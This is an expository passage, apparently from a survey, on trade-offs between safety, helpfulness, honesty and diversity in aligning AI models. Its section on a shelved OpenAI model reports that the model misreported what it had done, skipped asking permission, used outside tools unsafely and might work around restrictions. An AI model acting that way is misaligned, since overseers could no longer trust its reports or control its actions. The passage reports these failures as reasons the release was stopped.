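Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods made the models safer, without forcing a choice between safety and inclusivity. They emphasize that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Some of that gain may come from more training data, since there were 5,475 ratings of only 1,761 answers. Averaging still reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority voting did. This comparison is fairer because both methods leave at most one rating per answer. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3. Averaging preserves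 some of the third person's objection, which seems useful.

Safety and inclusivity can still conflict, since a developer who wanted only the lowest toxicity score might train on women's ratings and ignore men's. There is also no neutral way to measure toxicity, because groups of people disagree about what is toxic and GPT-4o-mini applies its own standard. The researchers tested each model at a temperature of zero, so the study shows whose views shaped a model's usual answer but not whether it can express several viewpoints.

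In one experiment, DPO on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 24.3 points, while DPO on both toxicity and emotional awareness ratings reduced it by 15.9. Joint training raised emotional awareness by 8.4 points, which was not significantly more than the 6.8 points from toxicity training alone. It therefore lost about a third of the toxicity reduction for little or no gain in emotional awareness. The two sets of ratings may have conflicted, since people also rated 21% of the emotionally aware answers as toxic. GRPO on the same joint data had smaller effects, reducing toxicity by only 2 points and raising emotional awareness by 2.9.

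### Weighted sums and minimum levels

The simplest way to balance two aims is to give each a weight and add up the weighted scores. Another way is to set a minimum for one aim and maximize the other. The two rules can lead to different choices on the results of Janiak and colleagues. Suppose a developer cares only about conciseness and refusing harmful requests. With equal weights, PPO averages 69 and DPO averages 57, so the developer picks PPO. If the developer requires the model to refuse at least 85% of harmful requests, only DPO qualifies.

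A weighted sum can also rule out a good compromise altogether. Here are three invented models, scored out of 100:

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Total, 40% weight on safety | Total, 45% weight on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 60 | 78 | 76.5 |
| Y | 70 | 80 | 74 | 74.5 |
| Z | 60 | 100 | 76 | 78 |

Raising the weight on safety from 40% to 45% changes the chosen model from X to Z. Y is not chosen at any weight, although it is on the Pareto frontier. A developer who wants the most helpful model with a safety score of at least 75 would choose Y.

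The developer could also send each request to X or Z at random. The system would average 75 for helpfulness and 80 for safety, which is better than Y. But an attacker could resend a refused request until it reached X, so the average would overstate the system's safety.

Training itself can be just as sensitive to the weights. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, and answer A scores 0.3 higher on helpfulness but 0.2 lower on safety. With equal weights, A's combined reward is 0.05 higher. With 30% on helpfulness and 70% on safety, it is 0.05 lower. The optimum of the KL-penalized objective turns these small differences into the following shares:

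| Weight on helpfulness | Share of answer A, β = 0.1 | Share of answer A, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 99.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 0.7% |

With a weak KL penalty, a modest change in the weights almost completely reverses the model's behavior. A developer who wants a mixture of the two answers would have trouble finding weights that produce it.

To apply a minimum during training, a developer can maximize

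helpfulness + λ · ( safety − minimum )

and keep adjusting λ, the weight on safety. Training raises λ while safety is below the minimum and lowers it, though never below zero, while safety is above. The developer doesn't have to guess the right weight. But at any given moment this is still a weighted sum, so in the example above training could swing between X and Z without settling on Y. Applying the minimum to finished models avoids that problem.

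A minimum is easier to debate than a weight, because "refuses at least 98% of harmful requests" has a plain meaning. But a minimum is only as reliable as the test used to check it. On a test of 500 harmful requests, a model with a true refusal rate of 97.5% still has about a 30% chance of reaching 98%. A developer who tests many versions and releases the first to pass will therefore sometimes release one that is below the minimum.

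### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessors but less safe in some respects. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

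Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This is how a minimum level works in practice, whereas under a weighted sum, large enough gains in ability could have made up for the decline in safety. OpenAI had already applied a similar rule at an earlier stage. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model before OpenAI's staff use it.

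The news reports don't give the model's test scores or the level it had to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether it failed a fixed threshold or OpenAI made a broader judgment. They also can't tell whether the gains caused the losses, though the two may be connected. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Persistence helps a model finish a long task, but it could also lead the model to work around a restriction when it should stop and ask. OpenAI evidently doesn't regard the conflict as permanent, since Zeff reports that it plans to make future models safer and expects them to be more capable too.

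### Averaging two models

Developers can also create compromises from models they have already trained. If θ₀ is the list of a model's parameters before preference training and θ₁ is the list afterwards, an averaged model has the parameters

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

where α sets how much of the change to keep. Trying several values of α gives a range of compromises without further training.

An example with one parameter, x, shows why averaging two models' weights can work well. Suppose a model's loss is x² on an old skill and (1 − x)² on a new aim. The original model has x = 0 and the trained model has x = 1, so each is perfect on one task and has a loss of 1 on the other. Sending each request to one of the two models at random gives an average loss of 0.5 on each task. The averaged model, with x = 0.5, has a loss of 0.25 on each.

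This advantage depends on the loss being convex between the two models. That isn't guaranteed in real networks, but it is more likely when one model was fine-tuned from the other.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF is a promising way to reduce the loss of general skills. To explain why, it adapts a theory of classification and compares similar tasks with unrelated ones. When the tasks are similar, the two models use features from a shared space, so the averaged model can draw on both sets. This suggests that averaging would help less when the new aim has little in common with the skill a developer wants to protect.

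### Choosing the balance at the time of use

A single compromise may suit nobody well because users want different things. A novelist wants more varied output than an accountant does, and a model that can adjust its behavior could serve both. Developers can train a model to follow a balance stated in the prompt, or steer its internal activity as it writes. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) applies steering to human values, and *VISPA* (2026) proposes selecting the relevant values automatically.

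Adjustable models still have to respond correctly to the setting. Models given a target level of confidence, for example, don't always change how often they abstain. Safety settings also need limits, since a user with harmful aims would choose the least cautious one. OpenAI avoids this problem by controlling the setting itself. It trained GPT-6 Astra so that the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, without applying the same level of caution to other users.

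### Trade-offs in image generators

Image generators face similar conflicts. In *Trade-offs in Image Generation*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on pairs of aims, using a vision-language model as the judge. Their benchmark, TRIG-Bench, has 40,200 prompts and covers ten aims, including realism, originality and agreement with the prompt.

More original images tended to match the prompt's style less well but its content better. The researchers suggest that models have limited capacity for both novelty and fine stylistic detail, but they didn't test this explanation. The benchmark's "diversity" category covers specialist knowledge and ambiguous prompts. No part of the benchmark measures how much a model's images vary when the same prompt is repeated.

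Among the text-to-image models, DALL-E 3 scored highest on all ten aims. The other models were therefore inside the Pareto frontier, even though the researchers found trade-offs within individual models. They mapped each model's trade-offs and used the maps to select balanced training images or rewrite prompts. This improved a model called Sana on all ten aims, by 1 to 18 points out of 100.

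## What the analogies explain and where they mislead

Researchers often describe these trade-offs with analogies, such as a tax that developers pay or a student who guesses in an exam. Each analogy implies predictions about what training will make worse and what would limit the loss, and experiments can test these predictions.

### A tax on alignment

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" rather than settling for a system that is merely competent. The talk, later published as *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), also covered ways to reduce the tax, so he did not mean a fixed amount. The LessWrong reference page *Alignment Tax* describes a range from "No Tax", where aligning a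 system sacrifices no performance, to "Max Tax", where it sacrifices all of it.

The word "tax" still suggests that there is always a loss. *SAVeR²* builds this into its definition by counting every gain as a tax of zero. In their work on gradient projection, Sun and colleagues subtract the score after safety training from the score before it, so their tax is negative when the score rises.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) reported an early example of a negative tax, where alignment improves performance, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two programming tests, smaller models did much worse with the prompt, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, which tests predicting a passage's last word, the prompt slightly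 lowered scores at every size, though changes in formatting had a far larger effect. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, and Askell and colleagues warn that stronger methods could reduce performance more.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) also found gains in large models. But it proposes a harder standard, that a truly helpful model should do as well without examples as an unaligned model does with a few. The same model could therefore show a gain against one baseline and a loss against the other.

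*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, separates lost performance from the expense of development and from delay before release. It defines the performance tax separately for each ability, and suggests measuring it by the extra computation a model needs to regain its old score. If the model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of questions, the extra computation is 30%. (The post says 40%, which counts the first attempt as extra.)

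How much a tax matters also depends on what the model is used for. The post suggests that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive for a company selling a model in a competitive market. But if automated alignment research would otherwise cost 1% of a new system's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

In later evidence, the loss from safety training depended heavily on the dataset and the method, which fits a variable loss better than a tax at a standard rate. Developers also determine much of this loss themselves, unlike a tax, which a government sets.

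### Helpful, honest and harmless

Askell and colleagues also defined an aligned assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the task efficiently, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right amount of uncertainty and doesn't mislead people about its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory output and refuses to help with dangerous acts.

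"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" predicts that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness will conflict, and distinguishes two kinds of conflict. One arises within a single person's interests, as when an honest answer hurts someone's feelings. The other arises between people, as when one person wants help building a bomb to use on others. The paper argues that the first kind is superficial if the terms are defined broadly enough. If harm is never in a person's best interest, and withholding a benefit counts as harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness become one standard, and honesty matters because people value it. Conflicts between people remain, because no assistant can fully serve two people who want incompatible things.

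This fits the evidence on over-refusal, where the hardest cases are those in which an account's owner and an intruder send the same question. The argument about a single person is less useful for training, because it implies that a best answer exists but not that a model will learn to give it. One reader may want both faithful summaries and lively stories, but in the HARPO experiments, training for either alone made the other worse.

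A short list can also use one word for qualities that conflict. Askell and colleagues found it "a bit ironic" that their models scored best on honesty, since the same models fabricated information in conversation. Their honesty questions measured accuracy together with expressions of humility and other qualities. Results on the MASK benchmark later showed that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

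### The exam and the dancer

Kalai and colleagues compare a hallucinating model to a student who guesses because a blank answer earns nothing. If the analogy holds, changing the grading should change the model's behavior. It does to some extent, both when a prompt states a penalty for errors and when training applies one.

However, a student can read the marking scheme and change tactics at once, whereas models adjust too little to a stated penalty and may need training to follow it well. The exam analogy also explains only why false statements survive post-training, not why base models make them.

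*Dancing in Chains*, the title of Wu and colleagues' paper on instruction following and faithfulness, suggests that a model can perform well under a constraint. Their results mostly support this, since models trained on data for both skills kept nearly all of each.

The image of dancing in chains is misleading because a constraint in training can help a model do better on another aim. Chains can't improve the best possible dance, since any dance possible in chains is also possible without them. Likewise, adding a requirement can't raise the best score any model could reach on another aim. But trained models usually fall short of that score, so a constraint can help, as gradient projection did with DPO.

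### Old skills and new ones

In research on learning, the stability-plasticity dilemma is that a learner that changes easily enough to pick up new skills may also overwrite old ones, but protecting the old skills makes new ones harder to learn. Sun and colleagues apply the idea to safety training, which has to change a model's behavior without disturbing what it already does well.

The analogy with continual learning offers a mechanism and a set of remedies, which the tax analogy does not. Continual-learning researchers mix in old examples, penalize changes to important parameters or alter the training steps. All three methods have counterparts in post-training: mixed datasets, the KL penalty (which limits changes in output rather than in parameters) and gradient projection. Adding projection to supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO raised the average performance gain from 34.0% to 42.7%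 in a Qwen model and from 19.7% to 33.0% in a Llama model.

Sun and colleagues point out that post-training changes the objective as well as the data, whereas most earlier work on continual learning assumes a series of similar tasks, such as one classification problem after another. They also list causes of lost ability other than interference, including poor data, a badly specified objective and tests that are sensitive to small changes.

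Two findings show the limits of the analogy to forgetting. Preference training would narrow a model's outputs even if the model forgot nothing, because the objective itself favors a few answers. In the study by Tice and colleagues, introducing good behavior early in pretraining, when the model had fewer old skills to overwrite, did not reduce the loss of ability, though this is only indirect evidence against the analogy.

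### One axis and four contexts

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, places all variation in a model's output on one axis, from uniform to varied. Neither end is good in itself. What matters is the aim of the task, and Dhingra groups tasks into four contexts:

| Context | Aim | Preferred output | Typical failure | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Correct facts and reliable reasoning | Uniform | Hallucination | Madness |
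| Interactional | Usefulness and novelty for the user | Varied | Repetitive ideas | Magic |
| Societal | Fair representation of people | Varied | Erasing or stereotyping groups | Sin |
| Safety | Robust behavior | Uniform | Unsafe answers when a request is reworded | Heaven |

"Magic" and "Heaven" refer to output that suits its context, while "Madness" and "Sin" refer to output that doesn't. For example, the inventiveness that gives a story a surprising plot is magic, but it would be madness in an answer about who runs Microsoft.

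The preferences have exceptions. Correct programs can differ in their code as long as they produce the same results. A chatbot should treat different users differently but stay consistent with each one. Some factual questions need more than one answer. Dhingra's example is "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" Joe Biden and Donald Trump are both correct, depending on the date.

Dhingra applies the framework to the question "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" For safety and factuality, the ideal answer is uniform, because the model should never recommend a dangerous dose and should keep to verified facts about drugs and their interactions. For usefulness, it is also varied, because the user needs to hear about a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy.

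This analysis is good, but it also shows that one axis is not enough. If a model gave the same list of six treatments every time, its output diversity would be zero, yet each user would still see a wide range of options. Dhingra distinguishes variety within an answer from variety between answers, but the axis combines them. In this example, the three aims don't conflict once we ask which part of the answer should vary.

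More uniform answers are also not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 30%. Training it to always give its most common answer raises its accuracy on that question to 100%. If the wrong answer is the one it gives 70% of the time, the same training lowers its accuracy from 30% to zero.

The framework also compares the contexts in pairs to find where they conflict. For example, leaving a patient's age and race out of a medical question can avoid stereotypes but make a diagnosis less accurate. Dhingra cites evidence that reward models trained for safety penalize African American English.

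Dhingra argues that convergence on safe behavior reinforces convergence on correct facts, but safety and factuality can favor different answers even when both favor uniform output. Asked for the lethal dose of a drug, a model trained only for factuality should state the correct figure every time, while one trained only for safety might refuse every time.

Experiments also count against the claim that factuality and safety improve together. When Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned a model to be more truthful, it refused fewer harmful requests. They found that this fine-tuning reduced the activity of attention heads involved in refusal while largely preserving the contribution of the others. Changing the heads shared by refusal and hallucination also made attacks succeed more often. Sun and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy in one of the models they trained. Both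 teams found ways to reduce the damage, so factuality and safety need not conflict, but improving one does not automatically improve the other.

Dhingra also links repetitive creative writing to safety training. Safety training can't be the whole cause, because Kirk and colleagues found less varied output in a model they had trained only to summarize Reddit posts. The framework is most useful for deciding what a task requires. Dhingra says it doesn't cover the mechanisms behind variation or prescribe how to resolve conflicts.

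### The alignment trilemma

A trilemma is a choice among three goods that nobody can have all at once. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that RLHF faces one. They say that no system can represent diverse human values, remain affordable to train and withstand attacks or changed conditions. They define the first and third properties as

representativeness: | E[ V_h(π) ] − V̂(π) | ≤ ε

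robustness: P( E[ V_h(π; a) ] ≥ V_min ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here V_h(π) is how much person h values the model π, E is the average over people, and V̂(π) is the estimate from the reward model. The letter a stands for a disturbance, such as a hostile prompt or corrupted training data, and V_min is the lowest acceptable average value. The remaining property, tractability, requires that data and computation grow no faster than polynomially with problem size.

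The claim assumes an unlimited population and an unlimited range of disturbances. Sahoo and colleagues say that for ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001, the number of operations grows at least as fast as 2ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context. With 50 dimensions, 2ᵈ is about 10¹⁵.

Such growth is plausible if a model must learn every combination of circumstances separately, but real preferences have more structure. If 50 yes-or-no features of a situation each add to or subtract from a person's rating, a model needs to learn about 50 numbers rather than 10¹⁵ separate ratings. Sahoo and colleagues accept that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the requirements in particular settings.

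The definition of representativeness is also weaker than the name suggests. It requires only an accurate estimate of the average, which could hide a minority who strongly dislike the model. If values lie between 0 and 1 and people can report them directly, about 18,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate one model's average value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a city or the whole world. Training needs more data because it compares many possible models, but the definition alone doesn't explain the paper's figure of 10 to 100 million samples.

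Even if the limit is real, a trained model that is far from it could improve on all three properties instead of having to "pick two." Sahoo and colleagues estimate that current systems have an ε of about 0.3, which leaves "vast room for improvement" before any theoretical limit. Ali and colleagues found something similar on a small scale, when keeping every rater's judgment reduced toxicity more than majority voting did.

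Much of the loss of minority opinions, which the paper also treats as a symptom of the trilemma, has a simpler cause in the small β common in preference training. Slocum and colleagues weaken the effect of a small β without an exponential increase in computation.

Proposed ways out of the trilemma include representing about 30 core values, such as human rights, or defending against 100 realistic scenarios instead of every conceivable attack. These compromises are sensible, but they involve balancing three quantities by degree rather than choosing two of them.

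*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) uses the name "Alignment Trilemma" in a separate framework about scores that improve while the qualities they are meant to measure remain uncertain. The paper offers the framework as a way to clarify hypotheses and terms, which is a more modest use of "trilemma".

### A frontier that can move

A better analogy comes from economics. A country that makes two goods has a frontier, which is the most of one good it can produce for each amount of the other. If some of its factories are idle, it can make more of both. New technology moves the frontier outward, and its shape depends on the goods.

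The same idea separates the parts of a measured loss. Let A₀ and A₁ be a model's ability before and after safety training, and s₀ and s₁ its safety at those times. Let F(s) be the highest ability that any known recipe achieves at safety level s, starting from the same base model. Then

A₀ − A₁ = [ F(s₀) − F(s₁) ] + [ F(s₁) − A₁ ] − [ F(s₀) − A₀ ]

The first bracket is the loss in score from moving along the frontier. The second is how far the new model falls short of the frontier, and the third is how far the original model fell short. In this invented example, the original model scores 60, while the best known recipe would give 70 at the same safety level. The best known score at the higher safety level is 66.

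| Recipe | Final score | Cost along the frontier | New shortfall | Original shortfall | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Good | 64 | 4 | 2 | 10 | −4 |

The good recipe produces a negative tax even though the frontier slopes downward, because the original model had so much room to improve. If researchers later found a recipe that scored 69 at the higher safety level, but none that raised the best score at the lower level, the drop in score along the frontier would shrink from 4 to 1.

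Each pair of aims and each kind of task needs its own frontier, since a factual question allows less variety than a request for a short story.
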